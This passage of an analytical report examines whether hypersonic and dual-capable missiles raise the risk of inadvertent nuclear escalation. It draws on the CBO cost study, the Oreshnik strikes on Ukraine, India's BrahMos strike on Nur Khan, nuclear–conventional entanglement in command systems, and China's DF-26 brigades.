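The study's main concession is that China could use a growing force of shorter-range missiles, some of them hypersonic, to threaten limited nuclear strikes and keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. That would be deliberate escalation, so better tracking would do little to prevent it. The study also covers Russia only briefly, though Russia already has a large nuclear arsenal and several hypersonic weapons.

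Fear of a fast strike on a country's leadership predates hypersonic missiles. In the 1980s the United States put Pershing II ballistic missiles in Europe, and Soviet leaders worried that the missiles could paralyse their command system before it could order a launch. Mikhail Gorbachev later compared them to "a pistol held to our head". Montgomery and Yoshihara point out that this fear helped to produce a treaty banning the missiles.

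The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives*, published in January 2023, examined whether cheaper weapons could do the same work as hypersonic missiles. It compared them with ballistic missiles carrying manoeuvrable warheads, which steer as they near the target. It estimated that 300 hypersonic missiles would cost $17.9 billion to buy and maintain for 20 years, against $13.4 billion for ballistic missiles of the same range. Both could strike quickly from outside the reach of enemy defences. Hypersonic missiles would probably be no more likely to get through unless the enemy had very effective long-range defences, which no potential adversary had deployed at the time.

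The office conceded that hypersonic missiles can fly beneath defences that intercept warheads in space, and that their manoeuvres make them harder for short-range defences to hit. The missiles would be most useful against targets that are both well defended and likely to move within minutes. The study does not assess nuclear escalation, but it implies that for many missions the cheaper weapon, a ballistic missile with a manoeuvrable warhead, may also be less ambiguous, because the defender can identify its approximate target much earlier in flight.

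*Hypersonic Myths and Strategic Realities* (Giboi, 2024), a prize-winning student essay in a Canadian journal, argues that hypersonic weapons cannot upset strategic stability while each side can be sure of retaliating. It draws on the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who wrote in 1990 that a disarming strike would require accurate intelligence on nearly every target and thousands of warheads. Faster missiles do not help an attacker find hidden submarines. Price also limits how many hypersonic missiles a country can buy. The Congressional Budget Office's study, as reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, estimated that each air-launched glider would cost $14.9 million and each ground-launched one nearly three times as much.

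Giboi accepts that weapons can affect the chance of war even if they do not decide it. Giboi also considers attacks on command systems riskier than attacks on nuclear weapons, because such attacks leave the victim's weapons intact. That risk matters because command posts are also likely early targets. Assured retaliation is a good reason not to start a nuclear war deliberately, but it prevents a mistaken one only if leaders under attack still trust that their forces will survive and obey orders.

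### What is in service in late 2026

China and Russia deployed hypersonic weapons before the United States, as Bloomberg's *Why the US Is Playing Catch-Up on Hypersonic Weapons* noted in April 2026. The first American one, Dark Eagle, entered service only in November 2026, when Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who runs the Army's munitions programmes, said that its first battery was "fully fielded", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Dark Eagle is a ground-launched glider with a range of more than 1,700 miles, according to Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General*.

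| Country | System | Type | Warhead | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Dark Eagle | Ground-launched glider | Conventional | First battery in service |
| United States | ARRW | Air-launched glider | Conventional | Ordered into production |
| United States | Conventional Prompt Strike | Sea-launched glider | Conventional | Not yet in service |
| United States | HACM | Air-launched cruise missile | Conventional | In flight testing |
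| Russia | Avangard | Glider on an ICBM | Nuclear | In service |
| Russia | Kinzhal | Air-launched ballistic missile | Either | In service |
| Russia | Tsirkon | Ship- and submarine-launched cruise missile | Conventional, possibly nuclear | In service |
| China | DF-17 | Ground-launched glider | Conventional, possibly nuclear | In service |

Kinzhal is in the table because Russia calls it hypersonic, although it carries no glider. Russia also uses the word for Oreshnik, a ballistic missile. The Chinese entry is probably incomplete. Montgomery and Yoshihara reported suspicions in 2023 that China could put gliders on several of its other missiles, including ICBMs. In July 2021, China tested a glider on a rocket that first went into orbit.

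In September 2026, the Air Force awarded a $694 million contract to produce ARRW, a hypersonic missile that B-52 bombers will carry. A former Pentagon official said such weapons would most likely be used against mobile missile launchers and command posts, much the same targets that Klare worried about (Harper, 2026, *Air Force launches next phase of hypersonic missile program*). The Air Force's hypersonic cruise missile, HACM, is further behind. *First Release Of USAF’s New HACM Hypersonic Cruise Missile Has Happened* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported in October that an aircraft had released it for the first time, over an Australian test range. The Navy is also testing a cheaper missile called Blackbeard and hopes to have a small stock within two years (Trevithick, 2026, *Blackbeard Low-Cost Hypersonic Missile Testing*).

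Dark Eagle has entered service, but the Pentagon's testing office said in March 2026 that it would not have enough data until early 2027 to judge the missile's effectiveness in combat or its ability to withstand a cyberattack, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026). The Army has nevertheless taken the missile abroad, to Australia for an exercise in July 2025 and to Guam by June 2026, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported.

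Russia has fired Kinzhal missiles at Ukraine since 2022. The United States had never fired a hypersonic weapon in combat by the spring of 2026, according to WKBW's *The US is preparing a new hypersonic missile*, and there are no public reports that it has since. It came closest during that year's war with Iran. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, asked for Dark Eagle because Iran had moved its missile launchers out of range of the Precision Strike Missile, according to the Miami Herald's *US seeks to deploy hypersonic missile for the first time against Iran*. The Precision Strike Missile was first used in combat in that war, but it is a short-range ballistic missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *New U.S. Short-Range Missile Fired Against Iran* (2026).

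## Can a defender tell whether an incoming missile is nuclear?

The United States debated whether other countries could tell a conventional missile from a nuclear one long before it had a hypersonic missile. In 2006 the Pentagon proposed putting conventional warheads on some of the Navy's Trident missiles, long-range ballistic missiles launched from submarines that had only carried nuclear warheads. Each of the 12 deployed submarines would have carried two conventional missiles and 22 nuclear ones, according to the Arms Control Association. A president could then have hit a terrorist leader or a weapons store anywhere in the world within an hour without using a nuclear weapon.

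Russian President Vladimir Putin warned on 10 May 2006 that launching such a missile could provoke "a full-scale counterattack using strategic nuclear forces". His chief of staff, Sergei Sobyanin, complained the next day that there was "nothing written on it to say what sort of warhead it is". Steve Andreasen, a former National Security Council official, recounted both remarks in the Arms Control Association's *Off Target?*. Andreasen thought that conventional missiles on land might be manageable, because the United States could put them at a separate base and Russia could recognise the launch site, whereas a submarine launch would give Russia no such clue.

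Many members of Congress had the same worry. Congress refused most of the $127 million the Pentagon requested for the first year. The next year, it turned down a request for $175.4 million and put $100 million into a shared research fund for fast conventional weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Warheads for Long-Range Ballistic Missiles*.

### The case for the Trident plan

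A National Research Council panel thought Congress had made a mistake. Its 2008 report, *U.S. Conventional Prompt Global Strike*, called the ambiguity problem "overstated". If the United States fired a Trident at a third country, Russian radar would probably show within minutes that it was not heading for Russia. Even if Russian leaders misread its path, they would see too few missiles to disarm Russia, so they could wait before responding.

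The panel also argued that people's assumptions about a weapon change with its use. B-52 bombers and sea-launched cruise missiles once had only nuclear roles, but militaries have since used them in conventional wars, and observers now expect them to carry conventional weapons. The panel expected the same to happen with Trident after years of public discussion and exercises.

A new missile with no nuclear history would not solve the problem either, because the United States could put a nuclear warhead on it and other countries would not simply take its word that it hadn't. A glider could be worse than a Trident, because its target would also be uncertain. Congress had nevertheless pushed the Pentagon towards alternatives to Trident, including gliders. Work on one glider, for use on a modified land-based missile, ended after test failures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Conventional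 Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2018).

The panel was much less reassuring about a strike on Russia or China. It thought the chance of an overreaction would still be extremely small, but higher than in other cases, because such a strike could only happen when tensions were already severe. China's smaller arsenal might also make its leaders somewhat more afraid of a small attack. The panel found it hard to imagine the benefits of hitting either country outweighing the risks. Its optimism therefore applies mostly to attacks on third countries, whereas Klare and Bugos were worried about war between nuclear powers.

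### What sensors measure

Neither infrared satellites nor radar can reveal what is inside a missile's casing, though radar can give some idea of the missile's size and shape. Engineers can fit either a nuclear or a conventional warhead into the same casing.

The uranium and plutonium in a warhead emit so little radiation that a detector generally has to be within tens of metres to pick it up. The radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so a detector that only just worked at 50 metres would receive a millionth as much at 50 kilometres, even if the air absorbed none of it.

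A warhead's weight affects a missile's range, which could occasionally reveal whether the warhead is nuclear. American intelligence reportedly estimates that Russia's SSC-8 cruise missile can fly 2,000 kilometres with a conventional warhead and 2,350 with a nuclear one, as Acton notes. An SSC-8 that flew more than 2,000 kilometres would probably be nuclear, but both versions can reach most targets.

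A defender therefore has to rely on what it believed before the launch. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why:

odds of nuclear after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if nuclear) / P(evidence if conventional)

Radar and infrared data are about equally likely whether the warhead is nuclear or conventional, because the missile looks much the same either way, so they barely change the odds that it is nuclear. Only evidence that is more likely with one kind of warhead than the other can change them. Suppose a defender puts the chance of a nuclear warhead at one in 1,000, then learns that the launcher had met a vehicle of the kind that transports nuclear warheads. If such a meeting were 50 times as likely for a nuclear missile as for a conventional one, the chance would rise to about 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how much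 a clue from before the launch can change the defender's estimate.

### Clues from before the launch

The location of the warheads is the most useful clue. In peacetime, China, Russia and the United States appear never to load nuclear warheads onto their dual-capable missiles and aircraft, and they often store the warheads at separate sites. Russia said in 2015 that all its shorter-range nuclear weapons were in central depots. A missile fired in peacetime from a launcher that has not been near a depot is therefore very unlikely to be nuclear.

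In a crisis, crews might load nuclear warheads and move out alongside conventional units. According to Acton, the most reliable way to know what a launcher carries is to track it continuously from the moment its crew loads the warhead. But crews would use camouflage and decoys to avoid being tracked, and an enemy might attack the tracking satellites. Other signs, such as escort vehicles or troops with nuclear training, suggest that nuclear warheads may be present but do not prove it. In Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, Russia has renovated a site that has partly buried bunkers and triple fencing. The bunkers look suitable for nuclear warheads, but satellite pictures cannot show whether any are inside.

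American officials have both overlooked nuclear weapons and assumed their presence on little evidence. In 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis, American analysts correctly identified conventional cruise missiles at four coastal sites in Cuba. They assumed that other missiles, still in crates, were also conventional. Those missiles were nuclear, and the Soviet Union had sent about 80 warheads for them. American officers then drew up invasion plans without knowing about these weapons. During the same crisis, President Kennedy's advisers assumed, with little direct evidence, that Soviet bombers in Cuba had nuclear bombs available.

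Leaders have a reason to assume the worst, since mistaking a nuclear weapon for a conventional one could harm them far more than the opposite error. This supports Klare's expectation that a defender would treat an unidentified missile as nuclear. But Kennedy's advisers made their assumption while planning, with days to think, and it did not commit them to firing anything.

Acton argues that ambiguity is probably more dangerous before a launch than after it. Ambiguity before a launch can last for weeks, which gives governments time to take steps short of nuclear use, such as raising their alert level or attacking launchers they believe are conventional. In the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, the United States wrongly believed Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt. That belief helped prompt an American nuclear alert, which may have prompted a Soviet one. Ambiguity before a launch can also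 affect countries that could never fire back before a missile lands. A government that has wrongly decided a launcher is nuclear will probably still think so when the missile is in the air.

After launch, a defender can still use the size of the attack as a clue. According to the 2008 panel, Russian spokesmen said they had known the Norwegian rocket of 1995 was not an American attack because the event was so small. But a small salvo suggests only that the attack is not a disarming strike. It could still be nuclear, because a single nuclear missile fired as a warning would look just like a single conventional one.

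### Three Oreshniks

Russia's Oreshnik is the clearest recent test of these clues. It is an intermediate-range ballistic missile that can carry nuclear warheads, and analysts believe it is a modified version of the older RS-26 Rubezh. It is hypersonic only in that it descends at up to about Mach 11.

Russia first fired an Oreshnik missile on 21 November 2024, at an industrial plant in the city of Dnipro. The second struck the Lviv region, in western Ukraine, on the night of 8–9 January 2026. Local officials said the target was a gas depot, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Russia fires Oreshnik hypersonic missile at Ukraine*, but FW MAG's *Weekend with Oreshnik in Kyiv* says it was a repair plant for Ukrainian fighter jets. The third struck Bila Tserkva, about 80 kilometres south of Kyiv, on 24 May 2026. It was one of 90 missiles that Russia fired that night, along with 600 drones, according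 to Chomsky's *Russia confirms Oreshnik use in massive missile and drone attack on Ukraine*.

None of the three Oreshnik strikes used a nuclear warhead, and the missiles seem not to have carried explosives either. The Oreshnik releases six blocks, which separate into 36 dummy bodies that do damage only by hitting things at great speed, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia carries out massive attack on Kyiv region, including Oreshnik missile strike* (2026). Ukraine's military identified the same payload each time, UNITED24 Media reported. All three strikes did minimal damage.

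Russia notified Washington before each launch through channels the two countries set up to reduce nuclear risk, and the American embassy in Kyiv issued a public warning the day before, according to FW MAG. bne IntelliNews' *Russia fires Oreshnik cruise missiles at Kyiv* reported that the May notice came under a 1988 agreement on ballistic missile launches. A government planning a surprise nuclear attack would be unlikely to announce it, so such notice makes a nuclear warhead much less likely, though it doesn't prove what the missile is carrying. President Volodymyr Zelensky warned Ukrainians on 23 May that a launch might be coming, citing Ukrainian, European and American intelligence, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia launched Oreshnik missile at Ukraine, Zelensky says*.

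European leaders condemned the third firing. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, called it "a form of escalation", and Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, called it reckless, DW reported. The White House had not commented on it by the evening of 25 May, whereas an American official had commented on the January firing within 48 hours, according to Grosswald's *Russia Launches Third Oreshnik in Saturation Strike on Kyiv*. There are no public reports that any government mistook one of these missiles for a nuclear weapon in flight.

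Russia does not appear to have hit Ukraine with a fourth Oreshnik missile. Ukraine's air force warned of another possible launch on 12 June (Orlova, 2026, *Russia May Launch Oreshnik Missile at Ukraine on Friday, Air Force Warns*). The count was still three on 11 September, when a member of the Russian parliament's defence committee threatened a fourth strike in revenge for a Ukrainian attack on Sochi (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times*). No public report of another has appeared since. The count may leave out a missile that failed, because a second Oreshnik reportedly came down in Russian-occupied Donetsk in May (*Орешник ракета*, a news page of the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal).

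Russia has also put the missile in Belarus. Its defence ministry released footage of an Oreshnik system there on 30 December 2025, and Ukraine's military intelligence chief said in September 2026 that units of Russia's 101st Missile Brigade were in the country (Terajima, 2026, *Units of Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus*). The deployment could make a future launch harder to interpret. The May missile came from Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia that foreign intelligence services know well. If a combat unit fired one from a field site in Belarus, observers would have to work out whether nuclear warheads had reached that unit, much as NATO already has to do in Kaliningrad.

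### Was the ambiguity an accident or the message?

The Oreshnik makes little sense as a conventional weapon. An analyst told Novaya Gazeta Europe that without a nuclear warhead it was no more dangerous than two Iskander missiles. Part of the problem, Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher at the University of Oslo, told the Kyiv Independent, is that a warhead hitting the ground at the Oreshnik's speed would disintegrate before it could explode. A nuclear warhead avoids this by detonating high in the air, but a conventional one would have to go off within a couple of metres of the ground. At Mach 11 a warhead covers two metres in about half a millisecond, and Hoffmann doubts that Russia can time an explosion that precisely.

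The Oreshnik may also be inaccurate and scarce. *Leaked Papers Show Why Putin’s Oreshnik Missile Might Be Missing the Mark* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) describes a leaked factory letter which suggests that faulty gyroscopes could cause misses of tens of kilometres. It also reports that the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, thought in June that Russia might have only one working Oreshnik left. Putin reportedly said that Russia had hit a "shed" on purpose. That could be an excuse for a miss, but if it is true, Russia did not launch the missile to destroy the target.

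The firings make more sense as threats. Observers widely saw the May launch as a signal to European governments that were increasing their military support for Ukraine, according to bne IntelliNews. Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, called it "a political scare-tactic and reckless nuclear-brinkmanship", as DW reported. Russia wanted its audience to remember that the missile could carry nuclear warheads, but by notifying Washington, it reduced the chance that anyone would think this missile was carrying them.

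Governments often send ambiguous nuclear signals. Perkovich (2026) gives the example of March 1969, when the Soviet Union raised the alert level of its missile forces in the Far East during border clashes with China. Outsiders have to guess whether a change like that is preparation for a launch, a warning to the enemy, or an attempt to protect the missiles from attack. Russia's intention with the Oreshnik is easier to guess. The firings were deliberate nuclear signalling, and they provide little evidence that a defender would mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear one.

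If Russia fires enough dummies, however, observers may come to expect them and mistake a nuclear warhead for a dummy. Acton suggests that Hiroshima was probably the only real case of a government misidentifying a warhead on its way to a target. American B-29s had flown practice runs over Japan in small groups, partly to get the Japanese used to them, and the defenders presumably did not realise that the bomber on 6 August 1945 was any different.

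### BrahMos and the 30 seconds

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, so their fighting in May 2025 is a closer test than the war in Ukraine. The fighting lasted four days and followed the killing of 26 tourists at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Saran's *Rethinking the nuclear dimension in India-Pakistan relations* (2025) reports that India struck Nur Khan, an air base in Rawalpindi, on 9–10 May. The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan?* (2025) reports that the base was one of 11 military installations India attacked.

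India used the BrahMos, a cruise missile that flies at nearly Mach 3, which is supersonic but not hypersonic. India classifies it as a conventional weapon.

On 3 July 2025 Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, told a Pakistani news channel that the armed forces had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the BrahMos missile India fired at Nur Khan might be nuclear. Lokmat Times' *'Pak military had less than a minute to react'* quotes him as calling this "a dangerous situation". NDTV's *Had 30-45 seconds to react* gives the same figure, but the English wording of his remarks varies between reports. Business Today's *'When India fired BrahMos at Nur Khan...'* (2025) has him referring to the government instead of the military, so his exact words are less certain than the figure.

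The figure of 30 to 45 seconds is plausible. At about a kilometre a second, a missile would cover 30 to 45 kilometres in that time, which is roughly how far away a ground radar could first see it if it were flying 70 to 160 metres up. But Sanaullah is a politician, not an officer who was watching the radar, and he may have had reasons to stress how dangerous India's attack was. The Indian newspapers that spread the remark also had a reason to like it. Lokmat Times presented it as an indirect admission of defeat.

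Even if Sanaullah was exactly right, it is unclear what Pakistan could have done with the answer, since by Acton's account only two countries can respond before impact, and Pakistan is not one of them. The half-minute was probably too short for any nuclear decision, which is frightening but also limits the damage a wrong guess could do. A longer period of uncertainty beforehand, with Pakistani officers wondering whether India was moving nuclear warheads, might have been more dangerous.

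Some Pakistani analysts doubt that the BrahMos is purely conventional. *Crisis by Confusion*, published by CISS, a research centre in Islamabad, argues that the missile's payload of 200 to 300 kilograms is large enough for a compact nuclear warhead. India could perhaps build a nuclear version, then, but the payload is not evidence that it has. Acton points out that many missiles and aircraft could carry a nuclear weapon without ever having a nuclear mission. The argument matters even if it is wrong, because what Pakistan's leaders believe about the BrahMos determines how they will interpret the next one fired towards Pakistan.

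In March 2022, a BrahMos missile flew into Pakistan in peacetime, and India said it had fired it by accident. CISS disputes this and warns that casualties could have created overwhelming pressure to fire back. Pakistan had received no warning of the missile, but it did not retaliate. The absence of a wider attack was probably the best clue that the missile was not the start of a war.

### Many firings, no nuclear reply

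Armed forces have used dual-capable weapons in combat for decades without provoking a nuclear response. Every American aircraft with a nuclear mission also has a conventional one, and B-52s have dropped conventional bombs in wars from Vietnam to Afghanistan. Russia has fired Iskander and Kinzhal missiles at Ukraine since 2022, and was still firing waves of ballistic missiles at Kyiv on 7 November 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Launches Three Waves of Ballistic Missiles at Kyiv*.

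This is good evidence that warhead ambiguity is not always dangerous, but much weaker evidence about a war between the United States and Russia or China. Most of the weapons hit countries without nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers watching could usually tell that the missiles were not heading towards them. India and Pakistan could have replied with nuclear weapons, but not before the missiles landed. Russia and the United States could reply before impact, but no nuclear power has fired a dual-capable missile at the territory of either.

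Attackers' past reasons for offering reassurance might also disappear in a larger war. Russia could warn Washington about an Oreshnik because the missile was heading for Ukraine. If Russia were attacking American bases, a warning would give the defenders time to move their aircraft, and they might not believe it anyway.

Defenders would also begin with different expectations. After thousands of conventional strikes, an observer in Kyiv has good reason to expect the next one to be conventional too. In a war in which Russia had threatened nuclear use and moved warheads out of storage, NATO officers might put the chance that a given missile was nuclear at 10 percent. The evidence in the earlier example, a meeting with a warhead transport vehicle, would then raise that chance to about 85 percent instead of 5, even with equally good sensors.

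Analysts disagree about how a government would respond if it believed an incoming missile was nuclear. The optimists Acton describes, much like Montgomery and Yoshihara, argue that Russia would have no rational reason to respond at once to a small attack, even if it wrongly thought the attack was nuclear. Pessimists share Klare's fear that a small attack might look like the start of a larger one, and add that even a low probability of nuclear war is too high. No government has had to make that choice, so the historical record cannot settle the disagreement. The optimists' argument is convincing for a missile aimed at an airstrip or a supply depot, but weaker for one aimed at something the defender needs in order to retaliate.

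## Why might a conventional strike be taken for the start of a nuclear attack?

Klare feared that a country might take a conventional strike on its radar for the prelude to a nuclear attack. If the country needed that radar for nuclear retaliation, losing it would also weaken its ability to retaliate, even if the attacker only wanted to win a conventional battle. Both ideas are much older than hypersonic missiles.

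### Posen and the Soviet submarines

In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, Posen (1982) examined this risk in a war between NATO and the Soviet Union in the far north of Europe. The Soviet navy kept many of its ballistic missile submarines in the Barents Sea, north of Norway. It also based attack submarines there that could sink ships carrying American reinforcements across the Atlantic. NATO had a good conventional reason to hunt the attack submarines close to their bases. But its crews would also find submarines carrying nuclear missiles in those waters, and might sink some of them. Each loss would leave Moscow with fewer weapons to retaliate with, and Moscow could not be sure that NATO meant to stop.

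Posen, an American political scientist, gave several reasons why leaders might not foresee this. Steps one side takes to protect itself can make the other less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. Armed forces tend to prefer offensive plans, which political leaders seldom study in detail. Once fighting starts, both governments have poor information about what their own forces are doing, let alone the enemy's. Posen feared that these pressures would push unprepared leaders towards decisions "they neither intend nor wish to make".

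Posen reasoned from war plans and geography because the two alliances never fought. His argument has still shaped most later work. A brief from the Atlantic Council (2021), a Washington think-tank, lists his 1991 book among the most important contributions, alongside later studies of China by Caitlin Talmadge and of command systems by James Acton. James Johnson, of the University of Aberdeen, has since used Posen's framework to ask whether AI-assisted conventional weapons would add to the pressures.

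### Why attackers want to hit shared equipment

*Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) describes how many radars, satellites and communications links now serve two purposes. American early-warning satellites and radars detect nuclear attacks and also alert the defences that shoot down conventional missiles. Russian early-warning radars also track objects in space.

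When a system with a nuclear role also does conventional jobs, each of those jobs gives an enemy a reason to attack it. The United States might destroy a Russian radar to stop Russia from using it to target American satellites. China might disable American warning satellites so that its conventional missiles could get past missile defences in the Pacific. Shared sites create a similar problem. Some Russian and American ports host submarines both with and without nuclear weapons, so a strike on a pier could damage either kind.

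In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) uses the term "incidental attacks" for conventional strikes that damage nuclear command systems as a side effect. He thinks the risk is growing. Conventional weapons have become better at reaching command systems, and the United States, Russia and China are all developing war plans that include attacks on them. The American nuclear command system, and probably the Russian and Chinese ones, rely more than before on equipment that conventional forces also use. The United States also keeps fewer backups, having cut costs after the Cold War, so losing one satellite or transmitter matters more.

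Whatever their effect on warning time, hypersonic gliders could add to the danger by giving the United States a new reason to attack Russia's early-warning satellites. Ground radars detect gliders late, so satellites would probably be the best way to detect a launch. Russian satellites that may have played no part in conventional war would then gain a role in one. Older missiles gave an attacker less reason to blind the satellites, which partly answers the objection that those missiles could already destroy a radar.

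Acton also worries that long-range hypersonic air-defence missiles could threaten flying command posts, the aircraft he considered the least vulnerable means of communicating with nuclear forces. This threat was a forecast in 2019, whereas gliders are now in service in all three countries.

### Misread intent and lost capability

If the United States destroyed a Russian early-warning radar to protect American satellites, Russian officers would first have to establish that the radar had been destroyed and wasn't just faulty. Then they would work out which approaches they could no longer watch, and whether other radars and satellites covered the gap. Their leaders would have to decide why the United States attacked it.

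How strongly the loss of a radar used for both conventional and nuclear operations suggests a coming nuclear strike depends on how often attackers destroy such radars in conventional wars. For example, Russian leaders might think that the chance of an imminent nuclear strike is one in 1,000, and that an attacker preparing one would destroy the radar 90 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, losing the radar would raise their estimate to only about 0.2 percent if an attacker fighting a purely conventional war would destroy it half the time, but to more than 4 percent if such an attacker would do so only 2 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies more generally. If armed forces attack shared radars more routinely, each attack is weaker evidence of nuclear intentions, but the victim loses more radars.

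Russian and Chinese leaders may be especially likely to misjudge intent. In Russia Matters' *Entanglement*, three Russian experts, Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov, say that politicians and officers in their country underestimate the danger of inadvertent escalation because of a deep-rooted belief that any escalation would be deliberate. Acton and his co-authors found little concern about it in China either. Leaders who assume that escalation is deliberate will tend to think that an enemy who hit their nuclear warning system did so on purpose.

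Even if leaders read the attacker's motives correctly, they would have lost the early-warning radar. If they relied on it to fire their missiles before incoming warheads landed, they might doubt that they could retaliate. An explanation from Washington might correct a mistaken belief about its intentions, but it would not restore the radar coverage. Only backup sensors, or weapons that could survive an attack without warning, would ease the doubt about retaliation.

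Acton and colleagues describe three ways in which such an attack could lead to escalation:

| Name | What the victim fears | Whom they expect it to affect | What might reduce the fear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crisis instability | Its nuclear weapons may not survive | Mainly Russia and China | Backup sensors and well-hidden weapons |
| Misinterpreted warning | A nuclear attack is coming | Especially the United States | A credible explanation, or sensors showing no attack |
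| Damage-limitation window | It will soon be unable to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons | The United States | Backup sensors for finding those weapons |

If a war turned nuclear, the United States would try to limit the damage by destroying as many enemy nuclear weapons as it could before they were fired. Finding mobile missiles takes good satellites and communications. A president who was losing these systems might not expect a nuclear attack that day, but might still feel that the damage-limitation window was closing and that the United States had to act now or lose the chance. This fear of losing a capability can arise even in a country whose own nuclear weapons are completely safe.

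The first responses to any of these fears would probably stop short of using nuclear weapons. Russia might disperse its mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or issue threats. If it lost its warning satellites, it might begin preparing its missiles for launch in case it lost its radars too. The United States might attack the anti-satellite weapons causing the damage, perhaps deeper inside enemy territory than it had struck before. Acton and his co-authors think that, in extreme circumstances, Russia might use a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping. But even a defensive step could make matters worse, because the other side might mistake it for preparation to fire.

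### A strike on a Chinese missile brigade

China's DF-26 is a truck-launched ballistic missile that can carry a conventional or nuclear warhead. Its range of roughly 4,000 kilometres is enough to reach the American bases on Guam. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has built up its DF-26 force, which seems to have completely replaced the older DF-21 in the nuclear role.

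In a war over Taiwan, China might fire DF-26 missiles at Guam. American commanders would want to destroy the launchers before they could fire again. They might find a brigade that had left its garrison but be unable to tell which launchers had nuclear warheads.

Suppose that the brigade has 24 launchers, six of them nuclear, and that the Americans destroy six at random. The chance that all six are conventional is

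(18/24) × (17/23) × (16/22) × (15/21) × (14/20) × (13/19) ≈ 0.14

so the chance of destroying at least one nuclear missile is about 86 percent. If only three of the 24 were nuclear, it would still be about 60 percent. The size and make-up of this brigade are invented, but the result would be similar for any brigade with even a modest share of nuclear launchers.

The loss would be small. Kristensen and his co-authors estimate that China has about 620 nuclear warheads, so six would be about 1 percent. Acton accepts that a limited strike like this could not undermine China's ability to retaliate. The greater danger is that Chinese leaders would see it as the first wave of a campaign against their nuclear forces. They might threaten nuclear use, fit warheads to more missiles or prepare to launch on warning. In the worst case, they might use a small number of nuclear weapons. Talmadge similarly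 argued in 2017 that wartime fears could make China especially pessimistic about the threat to its arsenal.

A strike on the brigade's headquarters could do more real damage than one on its launchers. China groups its missile brigades under regional bases, and Base 61, which covers the provinces facing Taiwan, has both DF-26 brigades and brigades with no nuclear role. If one headquarters passes orders to both, a bomb meant to stop conventional missiles could cut Beijing off from nuclear ones. According to Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, the Pentagon's 2019 report on China's armed forces acknowledged for the first time that attacks on command centres for conventional missiles could "generate nuclear use-or-lose pressures".

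China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first is the main reason to doubt the worst case. Liang (2026) reports in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* that the government repeated the promise in a white paper on 27 November 2025. Almost all Chinese analysts trust the pledge, according to Acton and his co-authors, but foreign experts are less sure that China would keep it after a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. If the American government shared those doubts and saw China disperse its remaining missiles to protect them, it might think China was preparing to use them.

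China is also moving towards the ability to fire back before incoming warheads land, which would make losing a sensor more serious. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that China's early warning system probably lacks dual phenomenology, the American practice of checking one kind of sensor against another. If an American conventional strike destroyed one of China's few sensors, Chinese officers would find it harder to confirm that no nuclear attack was on the way.

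### How far does China mix its forces?

There is strong evidence that the DF-26 can switch between conventional and nuclear roles. A 2024 report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency included a picture of the missile with a hinged door for loading either kind of warhead. The agency called this feature "unique among China's nuclear capable systems" and warned of inadvertent escalation, according to The Washington Times.

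The shift from the DF-21 to the DF-26 also made it harder to tell nuclear missiles from conventional ones. China built separate nuclear and conventional versions of the DF-21, and satellites could tell some of them apart. The nuclear DF-21A had a flat-topped canister on a tractor-trailer, while the conventional DF-21D had a canister with a long nose on a one-piece truck. A newer nuclear version may have been harder to recognise. Nuclear and conventional DF-26s may look the same from the outside, because crews can fit either type of warhead to the same missile.

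It's less clear whether individual brigades train for both nuclear and conventional roles. China has traditionally kept the two kinds of missile in separate brigades, which limits mixing even in wartime. Acton estimated how far apart the brigades would have to be based to avoid meeting, using a 1991 treaty that confined Soviet mobile missiles to areas of 125,000 square kilometres. A circle of that area has a radius of about 200 kilometres, so brigades based more than 400 kilometres apart would not meet if Chinese missiles kept to similar distances. In 2020 he found only one pair of brigades that might be close enough to meet and might have nuclear and conventional versions of the same missile. But a leaked Chinese military textbook from 2004 describes moving conventional missiles between regions during a war, which could bring other brigades together.

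In some places, the DF-26 may have made the distance between nuclear and conventional missiles irrelevant. According to Popular Science's *China's ambiguous missile strategy is risky*, a 2017 Chinese state television report suggests that the 646 Brigade, at Korla in western China, was already mixing nuclear and conventional roles. That is thin evidence for the whole force, and Kristensen and his co-authors do not know how many DF-26s have a nuclear mission.

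China's practice of storing warheads away from launchers also limits the danger at first. President Xi Jinping has purged the missile force's leadership, so Kristensen and his co-authors think he is unlikely to hand warheads over to the military in normal times. An American strike at the start of a war would therefore probably destroy launchers without nuclear warheads on them. The risk would grow if the fighting lasted and China began to move its warheads out of storage.

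The DF-17 glider, China's best-known hypersonic weapon, appears to contribute little to the mixing of conventional and nuclear forces. Some American analysts suspect that it can carry a nuclear warhead, but Kristensen and his co-authors list its known brigades as having no nuclear role. The DF-26, which causes most of the concern, is an ordinary ballistic missile.

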